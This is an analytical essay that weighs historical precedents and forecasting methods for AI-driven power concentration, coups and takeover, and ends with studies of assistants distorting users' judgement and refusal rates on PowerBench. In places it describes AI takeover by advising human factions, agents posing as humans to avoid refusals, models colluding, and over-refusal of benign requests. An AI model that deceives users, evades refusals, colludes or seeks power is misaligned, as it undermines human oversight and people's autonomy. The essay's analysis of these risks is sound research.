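Norway is the usual counterexample. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women in 1913, long before drillers found its first large oil field in 1969. Oil made the state rich without weakening its constitution or voting rights. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year.

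Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether earlier institutions make this difference. They compared each of 12 oil countries with a stand-in that had a similar history, made by blending several countries without an oil shock. On average, democracy in the oil countries ended up 8% below the stand-ins. Countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, showed no significant change. The main test starts from the year when a country's discoveries passed their peak, so it mostly shows how rulers behave once the remaining oil looks scarcer, rather than when they suddenly receive a lot of new money.

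Guyana is now getting that flood of oil money. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil already provides over 37% of government revenue. In December 2018 the government lost a vote of no confidence. It delayed the election for more than a year, lost, and then refused to concede for five months. Drawing on interviews with politicians, diplomats and local experts, Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, trace this crisis to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country rather than to the resource curse. The same governing party had seized power in 1968, long before anyone found oil in commercial quantities.

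The dates support Swenson and Schmoll's explanation, since the crisis began before oil production did. The prospect of oil money could still have given politicians more reason to cling to office, and Swenson and Schmoll's argument depends on showing that the older divisions explain the crisis well enough without it. The government's budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, but this increase is too recent to show what the money will do over decades.

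### Conscription, taxes and the vote

States have also needed people as soldiers. When Sweden expanded conscription in 1901, campaigners for voting rights used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun", and a reform in 1909 gave nearly all men the vote for the lower house of parliament. But Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 and still gave extra weight to the votes of its biggest taxpayers until 1918. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, while its army was made up of volunteers. Conscription may have strengthened some demands for the vote, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for reform.

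Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) compares suffrage reforms around the world. It concludes that poorer men mostly fought their way into the electorate, while women gained the vote largely because parties hoped to win their support. Neither route required the state to need these people as soldiers. Switzerland conscripted men but did not need women in its army, and it refused women the vote in national elections until 1971.

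There is better evidence that mass armies led states to tax the rich. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000 for *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012). Top rates rose sharply in countries that fought wars with mass armies, defined as at least 2% of the population under arms. Extending the vote made little difference. Top income tax rates also rose sharply in the First World War, from 7% to 77% in the United States. Scheve and Stasavage attribute these increases to the argument that if the state conscripted the poor to fight, it was only fair to tax the rich more heavily.

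Mass armies then became less useful, which provides a rare test of what happens when states no longer need large numbers of their people as soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage examined the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and long-range precision weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Nobody lost the vote as a result, but top tax rates fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988 in the United States, and from 83% to 40% in Britain over roughly the same period.

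This evidence is moderately reassuring about formal rights, but less so about what people can obtain with them. The end of conscription can't be the whole reason for the tax cuts, since governments also worried about slow growth and capital moving abroad. Both countries needed their citizens' work and taxes throughout, so the end of conscription removed only one of several reasons to keep citizens content.

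### The threat of revolt

Rulers can still fear people whom the state doesn't need. In the models of concession described earlier, elites share power because they fear revolution. Counting riots and reforms can't test this well, because governments sometimes reform before anyone riots. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen instead measured the threat in each country by revolutionary events in other countries, which its rulers would have noticed but its own reforms were unlikely to have caused. They found that in 12 European countries between 1820 and 1938, franchise extensions were more likely after such events elsewhere.

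Sweden again shows how this could work. It stayed neutral in the First World War, so it had no returning army to reward. In November 1918 revolution broke out in Germany, and within weeks Sweden's conservatives dropped their long resistance to votes for all adults.

Aidt and Raphaël Franck found a similar effect inside one country, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They counted the Swing Riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 constituencies. Those closer to the violence elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the Great Reform Act followed in 1832. The riots didn't save the rioters' jobs for long, but they seem to have changed who governed Britain. The rioters gained little, because the act gave the vote mainly to the middle classes.

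When the tsar created elected local councils in Russia in 1864, peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often, according to *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), by Paul Dower and colleagues. This still fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because peasants who could rebel at any time could enforce promises without holding seats, whereas people who were dangerous only briefly needed permanent representation. Citizens without secure formal rights could therefore be relying on a threat of revolt that AI may remove.

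Present-day repression is part of the evidence on whether AI removes it. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China and Russia, but also in the United States and Italy. In 2021 only a few repressive states used AI much for this. AI has since become cheap enough for poorer governments to sift messages, bank records and drone footage with it. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big factor in the increase, though the scores also cover censorship and internet shutdowns, which governments can impose without AI.

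They also describe the same technologies as tools of resistance. Young protesters with smartphones forced out the leaders of Bangladesh and Nepal, and in Hungary new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. These cases count against the view that surveillance has already made protest futile. Boix was more pessimistic in 2021, noting that researchers had found little evidence that digital technology helped opposition movements democratize authoritarian states. The disagreement is partly about starting conditions, since Hungary still held elections that an opposition could win.

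Bangladesh also shows the importance of soldiers who can refuse orders, which an automated state would lack. In August 2024 the army declined to enforce a curfew against the protesters, and the prime minister fled the country. Phones had helped the protesters gather, but the soldiers' refusal decided the outcome.

### The Black Death, west and east

The plague of 1347–1351 made labour scarce across much of Europe, so workers should have gained influence everywhere if being needed were enough. Workers in England eventually did. Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages at pre-plague levels, but employers competed for workers and paid more. Real wages roughly doubled over the next century. The authorities crushed the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, yet serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500.

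Lords east of the Elbe tightened their control over peasants. A Polish law of 1496 restricted peasants' right to leave their villages, and another in 1520 required them to work at least one day a week on their lord's land. Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants to the land permanently. The lords had a strong motive because a peasant who left was now hard to replace.

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain how scarcity can lead to either outcome. It makes each worker's output more valuable, which makes it more tempting to hold workers by force. But it also gives workers better places to run to, which makes force more expensive. Some invented numbers show how the balance can tip. Suppose a peasant's work is worth 12 to a lord before the plague and 20 afterwards, a free worker's wage rises from 6 to 18, and a serf costs 6 to feed. The lord then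 keeps:

| | With free workers | With serfs, if guarding each one costs 5 | With serfs, if guarding each one costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 6 | 1 | −9 |
| After the plague | 2 | 9 | −1 |

The plague makes serfdom worthwhile for the lord if guarding serfs is cheap, but if it is expensive, perhaps because runaways can hide in a nearby town, he does better to pay the higher wage.

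In a 1976 article, the historian Robert Brenner argued that power relations between lords and peasants accounted for the difference, because western peasants had stronger village communities with which to resist. The comparison is imperfect because eastern serfdom took up to three centuries to develop, the plague may have killed fewer people in parts of the east, and lords there could profit by exporting grain to western cities. But it is good evidence that labour scarcity alone didn't determine who gained.

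Boix describes something similar in the first factories. Employers couldn't run them without workers, but the workers were unskilled, so any one of them was easy to replace. Wages stayed low, and only well-off men, if anyone, could vote. In the twentieth century, semi-skilled and skilled workers became central to production, their wages rose, and democracy became secure in the advanced economies. On this account, workers' influence depends on how hard they are to replace and how easily they can refuse to work. AI could therefore weaken them well before the economy stops needing people, by giving employers a credible alternative.

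As in the eastern case, a lord who needs serfs has a reason to coerce them and a reason to keep them fed. If machines did the work, he would have neither reason. People might escape forced labour, but they would also lose the protection of being needed.

### How much partial independence can show

Every state in this record still needed people for something. Saudi Arabia's government got most of its revenue from oil in 2011, but when uprisings spread through the Arab world that year, the king promised around $130 billion for housing, jobs and benefits. He needed little tax from his subjects but still had reason to fear them. The promises brought Saudis money but no new control over the government.

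Bahrain's monarchy came closer to not needing its people. It recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad, and few from the country's Shia majority. When mass protests broke out in 2011, these forces cleared the protesters from the capital after Saudi and Emirati units arrived to support the government, and the monarchy survived. Police with no ties to the protesters are probably the closest parallel to automated police in recent history.

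Medieval rulers did this on a larger scale. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), compare European kings, who had to bargain with local lords for troops, with Muslim sultans, who imported enslaved soldiers called mamluks. This left the sultans' local notables with less bargaining power, as the disempowerment claim predicts. But the sultans came to have shorter reigns than European kings, and in 1250 the mamluks took over Egypt themselves. The local notables did not regain their bargaining power under mamluk rule.

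These cases could understate the effect of full automation, because the rulers still needed human soldiers and officials, who might desert or demand concessions. They could also overstate the danger to established democracies, since most of the rulers had never faced a serious election. Boix gives reasons to think rich democracies would hold up better. He attributes their good record so far partly to the end of mass poverty and to wealthy people minding taxes less when everyone is richer. Poorer countries have less protection, and may also lose the factory jobs that made them richer if robots let companies move production back to their customers' countries.

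But average income may stop being a good guide. In the rich democracies of the past, most people earned their share of it by working. Under what Boix calls full automation, all income would go to the owners of capital, and a country could be very rich on average while most of its people earned nothing. Boix thought partial automation was more likely, with companies still needing highly skilled workers. Even then, companies that hire few people would gain little from public schools and hospitals, so their interests would differ from those of voters. Political influence can also shift while everyone keeps the vote. In the 1980s, the richest 0.01% of American households and the trade unions gave similar amounts to federal election campaigns, but by 2012 the households gave four times as much as the unions.

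Norway is limited evidence about states that are fully independent of their people, because its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and relies on human judges, police officers and tax officials, any of whom could refuse an unlawful order. Its institutions have held up under large oil revenues, but they have never had to work without those people.

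## The claim that a technological lead brings dominance, against past leads

A government that no longer needed its own people could still lose a war to foreign rivals. In the technological-lead scenario, that check fails too, because a state, company or AI system gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to Bostrom's book, distinguishes having this advantage from using it to set up a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world.

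*The Free World Must Prevail*, in Situational Awareness, claims that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will have a decisive military advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes the opposite view in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's guide. He argues that new technologies usually spread because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and gains more by selling an invention than by hoarding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else.

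They disagree about how long a lead lasts and how much control it buys. Past leads provide some evidence on both.

### Small armies against empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three early sixteenth-century campaigns, in which small European forces defeated much larger powers, to argue that an AI system could take over without godlike abilities. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and captured the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage, though the Spanish did not complete their control until 1572. From 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops.

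The size of the conquerors' technological lead varied. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned in earlier conquests.

Several readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. This answers part of the objection, but smallpox killed the next Aztec emperor within months, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo accepts that disease may have helped by causing chaos, so the American cases are better evidence about societies already in crisis than about stable ones.

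Local allies matter even more. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Roughly 99% of his army was local, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered an empire. Kokotajlo counts the allies as part of the precedent, since an AI system could likewise advise one human faction against another and end up in charge. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their former allies. The most useful lesson of the three cases seems to be that a small force can take power through local allies, though this depends on the other side being divided.

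Kokotajlo denies choosing only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas. But there were failures elsewhere. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent until the 1880s. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival traders. A modest lead sometimes brought conquest, but opponents who survived the first encounter could adapt.

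### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialised first, and its share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880. These estimates come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*:

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
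| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

A different series from Fordham University gives Britain 31.8% of industrial production in 1870 and 14.0% in 1913, by which time the United States and Germany had passed it. The two series differ on the size of the lead, but both show that it had gone by the First World War. The lead in output per head lasted a little longer than the lead in total output. In 1870 only Australia produced more per head than Britain, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). Macmillan's figures show Britain still ahead of the United States in industrial output per head in 1900, but behind by 1913.

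Britain tried to stop others from copying its technology. The law barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the machine designs, sailed for America in 1789 and helped to start the American cotton industry. The United States also had more land and, eventually, far more people, so it could overtake Britain as well as catch up.

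The same table contains better evidence for the dominance claim. By 1900 Europe and the United States made about 86% of the world's manufactures, while the shares of China and South Asia had collapsed. Britain used its lead to defeat China in the Opium Wars and to strengthen its control of India, though its conquests there had begun before industrialisation. Industrial methods spread quickly to self-governing countries that could choose to adopt them, including Japan, but India under British rule couldn't even set its own tariffs. So a group of countries came to dominate much of the world, although none of them could dominate the others in the group.

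### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, and few technological leads have been so complete. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a trust run by General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

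They were wrong partly because uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it. Soviet agents inside the American project had also passed on a great deal of information, and Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Even so, Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Americans did. Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its bomb about four years after the Americans, but it still had to do the industrial work.

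The United States gained surprisingly little from its monopoly on atomic bombs. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the Americans flew in food and coal. They had only about ten bombs in 1946, and most of their bombers needed bases in allied countries to reach Soviet cities. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in reply to an atomic attack. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that supporters of control did not want a simple ban because it would have given up the technology's benefits.

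Whether the United States could have used its early nuclear lead to rule the world is disputed. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured preventive war, and a contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the country probably had a decisive advantage and chose not to press it. The case shows that a country with a lead may choose not to seek dominance, but leaves open whether it would have succeeded. It therefore offers limited reassurance about AI. A president had to consider voters, allies and the risk of a disastrous war, whereas Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage.

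After 1949 the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but deterrence reduced the advantage this gave it. In 1962 it had about 25,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,300 and still had to bargain over Cuba, because even a few surviving Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities. Deterrence would also constrain a country that led in AI, unless its lead let it find or disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

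Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that far fewer countries built nuclear weapons than people once expected, and treats this as a counterexample to the idea that powerful technologies always spread widely. Treaties and alliances probably explain much of this. But they did not stop the leader's main rival from building them, and that rival matters most for a claim about world domination.

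### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's outgrowing argument avoids the problem of deterrence by relying on growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger. The gap between leader and follower can widen even if the follower takes the same path, because the leader reaches each faster stage first.

Forethought gives the example of a country that is 50% bigger than its rival when both grow at 3% a year. It is about 14 years ahead. If it remains 14 years ahead while growth accelerates, the results are:

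| Output doubles every | Doublings in 14 years | Leader's output ÷ follower's | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 7 years | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 years | 7 | 128 | 99% |

If the follower is L years behind and output doubles every D years, the leader's output is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. AI might make D very small, but copying shrinks L. In the last row, if the follower cut its delay from 14 years to one, the leader's output would be only 1.4 times as large.

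Forethought gives a good reason to expect such copying. AI companies in the leading country could supply thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. If German workers learned from American AI how to build advanced robots, the robots and the factories that made them would be in Germany. The leader also depends on other countries for essential goods such as chip-making machines. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, though a leader that expected very fast growth could accept the loss or withdraw from trade gradually.

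The United States would also have to raise its share of world output from a quarter to more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 72%. That precedent looks generous, because on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates Britain's share rose from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870, and the rise is eightfold only if measured from about 1500. A threefold rise would take the United States to around half.

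Alliances could supply the missing output, since the United States and its allies produce more than half of the world's total. But members of a bloc would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this. Allies who make essential parts could also demand a say in how the leader used its position.

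AI might make espionage harder. One commenter on Forethought's post argued that once AI systems replace the staff, no employees remain who could leak secrets, so even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. That would rule out the method used by Slater and the Soviet spies, but customers could still take robots apart or train their own AI on a leader's outputs. The exception for attack also matters, because nuclear-armed rivals who expected to become irrelevant within a few years would have strong reason to threaten war. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of the analysis.

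### An index built on steel and soldiers

The usual measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War project calculates for every state from 1816 to 2022. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* defines a state's score as the average of its shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

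The United States in 1945 has the highest score in two centuries of records, according to *cow_nmc*, part of the documentation for the research tool peacesciencer. Even so, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage, or at least did not use one.

An invented example shows how the index could miss the power a country gains from AI. Suppose a country has 6% of the world's population, 5% of its urban population, 4% of its steel, 15% of its energy use, 6% of its soldiers and 30% of its military spending. Its score is the average of these shares, 11%. If machines replace half of its soldiers, the score falls to about 10.5%, however good the machines are. If new data centres then raise its share of energy use to 18%, the score returns to 11%, even if the country has the world's only superintelligent AI.

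A single data error can also distort the index. Correlates of War once corrected a mistyped figure for Russian troops in 2000, which cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. A deeper problem is that the index counts a country's resources without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and defend its people. This helps explain why China has outranked the United States on it since the 1990s. *The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) subtracts these costs and finds that net resources predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross resources do.

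Newer indices, such as the Pardee Institute's *National Power*, add technology and alliances. But Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, doubts that any single number can measure national power, because nobody can say how many diplomats are worth one aircraft carrier. Kitchen recommends studying each domain separately and defining advantage in each, for example as rank, the size of the gap or distance from the frontier. For AI, the outgrowing argument is a reason to measure how many months a rival lags and how fast capabilities are improving.

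### The gap in computing capacity

Computing capacity is probably the best single indicator of who could lead in AI, and by that measure the United States is far ahead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

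A sevenfold gap in computing capacity can be a short lag in time if the country behind can expand quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, China's total capacity would reach the present American level in about 16 months. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest that China's capacity can't grow that fast, at least while export controls hold.

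Smuggling weakens those controls, however, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity by the end of 2025. Ideas are even harder to contain. Forethought notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. The American share of computing capacity is also smaller than the 97% of known uranium that Groves controlled in the 1940s. This lead could still last longer than the four-year nuclear monopoly, because building a semiconductor industry is harder than finding new ore. But private companies own most of the chips in the United States, so the national share doesn't show how far the government could direct their use.

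## Turning scenarios into forecasts and measurements

A country's share of the world's AI chips is an indicator, a measurable quantity chosen to show whether a scenario is coming about. It is relevant to one step of the technological-lead scenario but provides little evidence about the others. Choosing indicators for a whole scenario requires breaking it into steps and identifying which ones can be checked.

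### From a story to a set of questions

The story first has to become a list of atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader could dispute separately. If someone could accept one half of a claim and reject the other, it needs splitting again. "Humans remain in the loop", a common reassurance about automated decisions, contains at least five claims. Suppose an AI system selects military targets and an officer has to approve them:

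| Claim | A question that evidence could settle | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person has a place in the chain of decisions | Does every strike wait for the officer's approval? | The system may fire alone if it loses radio contact |
| That person gets the information needed to judge | Does the officer see the evidence behind each recommendation? | The screen shows only a score |
| There is time to act before the decision takes effect | How long does the officer have for each target? | Twenty seconds |
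| The person has the authority to refuse | Can the officer say no without a superior's consent? | A commander has to confirm each refusal |
| Refusing changes what happens | What became of the last 50 targets that officers refused? | The system sent them to another officer, who approved them |

Suppose an auditor finds that each of the five claims holds in 90% of cases. All five hold together in 90% of cases if the failures always coincide, in 59% if they are independent, and in 50% if no two ever coincide. To find out how often humans are in the loop, the auditor therefore has to check all five claims on the same cases.

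Each claim also has to be resolvable, meaning that people who disagree about it can agree in advance on what would settle it. "AI can replace most human workers" is too vague. A resolvable version is "Before 2030, an AI system will complete without help more than 80% of the tasks in a named set, each of which takes human experts over a week." This version is narrower, since an AI system could pass the test while employers keep their staff because the system is expensive or the law requires a human signature. A second question would have to cover how many employers have actually replaced people.

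The next step is to connect the claims in a causal map, in which arrows show which claims make others more likely. Forecasters can then compare the maps of rival scenarios to find where they first disagree, a process they call crux discovery. One rival to gradual disempowerment is the view that AI is a normal technology, which firms and governments will adopt much more slowly than researchers improve it. The disagreement between these two views about the speed of adoption seems more basic than any disagreement about whether defensive AI will become stronger than offensive AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up adoption, because decision-makers who keep people in their jobs will lose out to those who don't. Data on how fast ministries hand work to AI would therefore distinguish the two views better than a contest between hackers and defenders.

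Causal maps also show which assumptions a policy depends on. Nationalising the leading AI companies makes sense only if the best systems and data centres are concentrated enough for a government to take them over. Nationalisation would make a coup by company executives harder but could make one by a head of government easier.

These maps will always leave out some causes and show others at the wrong level of detail, and a tidy diagram can imply more certainty than the evidence supports. There is also no clear rule for when to stop splitting claims. The officer's 20 seconds might be enough for a tank in a desert but far too little for a car in a city, so even that claim could be split in two.

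### A 23% chance that a few people control the future

A forecaster can assign a probability to each path through such a map. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, does this for takeovers by very small groups. It estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

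Most of these takeovers involve a head of government. The two routes that contribute the most are an autocratic state pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main obstacle on these routes is the company's home government, which is well placed to notice the threat and strong enough to block it.

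The 23% is a considered opinion. The ranges around it are wide, and nonplus arrived at them by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistencies, such as a route that someone rates as likelier than one of the steps it requires. It can't make the inputs more accurate, and small differences in them can change the result a lot. If a route has four steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the route has about a 6% chance. At 60% per step the chance is 13%, and at 40% it is under 3%. Few people can tell whether their own hunch is nearer 40% or 60%, and someone who is too pessimistic about one step may well be too pessimistic about the others.

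The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would multiply 23% by 0.8 and then by 0.5 to get about 9% for this kind of outcome. Because the estimate assumes that AI systems are aligned, it leaves out the coup leader who unknowingly acts as a front for them. It also leaves out a permanent oligarchy of a thousand families, which most people would consider a catastrophe.

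Events will barely test the forecast. Suppose someone thinks 23% and 5% are equally likely to be the right number, and superintelligence arrives, aligned, without a takeover. That outcome had a 77% chance on the first view and 95% on the second. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the lower number should rise only from 50% to 55%. Forecasts about the steps can be tested much sooner and more often. For example, nonplus's low figure for company leaders depends on governments being able to rein in AI companies, and there should be many chances to see whether they do.

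Each route's share of the risk is probably more useful than the total. If heads of government account for most of the danger, a plan that only protects AI companies against their own executives misses most of it. Legislatures would also need to know what a president's AI systems will do when the president gives an unlawful order.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (July 2026), the Council on Foreign Relations reports that 75% of the foreign policy experts it polled expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70% thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors. This gives a different impression of the companies from nonplus's estimates, but the two are compatible, because a company can gain a lot of leverage over a government and still lose if the government decides to stop it.

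The survey's percentages are shares of people, so they shouldn't go into a model as probabilities. Of the experts surveyed, 46% expected the ability to build the best AI to stay with a few actors and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors, with few answers in between. A forecaster who averaged these answers would describe a moderately concentrated world that hardly any of the experts expected. The experts probably disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few actors can afford, or whether a breakthrough will make the best models small and cheap enough for many to build. Tracking the cost of matching the best models would show well before 2035 which group is right.

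### What happens to people who ask AI for advice

Gradual disempowerment requires people to lose influence as AI takes over their thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of this in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. An automated tool rated and grouped the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private chats.

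In the study's definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. The study's example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince them that the land is already degraded, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they love, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their views but that they send anyway for lack of time. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values or does next, so the study mostly measures the potential for these harms.

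Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of a person's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, which makes harm more likely. The problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word across 50 to 100 exchanges, and a few later regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

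Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why. The cause might be newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, or users trusting AI with more personal matters.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that measured only satisfaction could therefore see its scores rise while its assistant distorted people's judgement more. Developers also train assistants with preference models, which predict the answers people will like. Even a preference model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

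The study addresses one link in the scenario, the effect of AI on people's own judgement. Sharma and colleagues suggest how this effect could connect to the rest of the scenario. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but produce things their human members don't really endorse, work that shapes the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

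The study can't show whether institutions still respond to people. If someone writes a careful, sincere comment about the forest and an automated planning office ignores every comment it receives, the writer still counts as fully empowered under this definition. The definition also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needed it to see clearly or to act on their values. A country could therefore score well even if its officials had forgotten how to run a tax office, as long as they didn't yet need to run one.

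### Whom AI models help to gain power

The coup scenario raises a different question, which is whether AI systems would refuse to help. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested this with 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They wrote 576 requests for help with shifting power, in settings from the workplace to government, and 192 control requests that shift no power but that models tend to refuse anyway. Another AI model judged whether each answer gave any real help. The average refusal rates were:

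| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

The three kinds of power request had the same order of refusal rates in all 24 models. Models refused to help take power more often than the 17.6% obtained by adding the first two rows (3.1% and 14.5%). They refused these requests 13.8% of the time when an individual would lose power and 41.3% of the time when a whole society would. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models. Someone who wants help can choose a compliant model, so the lowest rate may matter more than the average.

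When Martorell and colleagues had the user claim to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shift power and rose by about 40% for the controls. Models were also somewhat less willing to help Americans take power from others than to help others take power from Americans, whichever country had built the model. When nobody lost power, they slightly favoured American users. These national biases were small, with raw refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points in comparisons between the American and Chinese sides. Many models refused more often in some languages than in others, but which languages these were varied by model, so the differences largely cancelled out across models.

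These results help test the coup scenario's claim that AI systems would not refuse to help, but only for publicly available models. All three risk factors in *AI-enabled coups* involve systems that secretly or openly serve a few people. A model built to obey one person could help that person with everything and still pass PowerBench if it treated everyone else normally. The models' reluctance to help AI agents is mildly encouraging about AI takeover, but it gives an agent a reason to pose as a human. The benchmark also doesn't test whether copies of one model would help each other.

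A high refusal rate isn't always good either. The requests specify no method and exclude harmful or illegal methods, so "taking power" includes winning a competitor's licence or a superior's job. A model that refused all such requests would protect whoever already holds power. Across all the power-shifting requests combined, models refused dominant users somewhat more often than newcomers, which is safer than the reverse.

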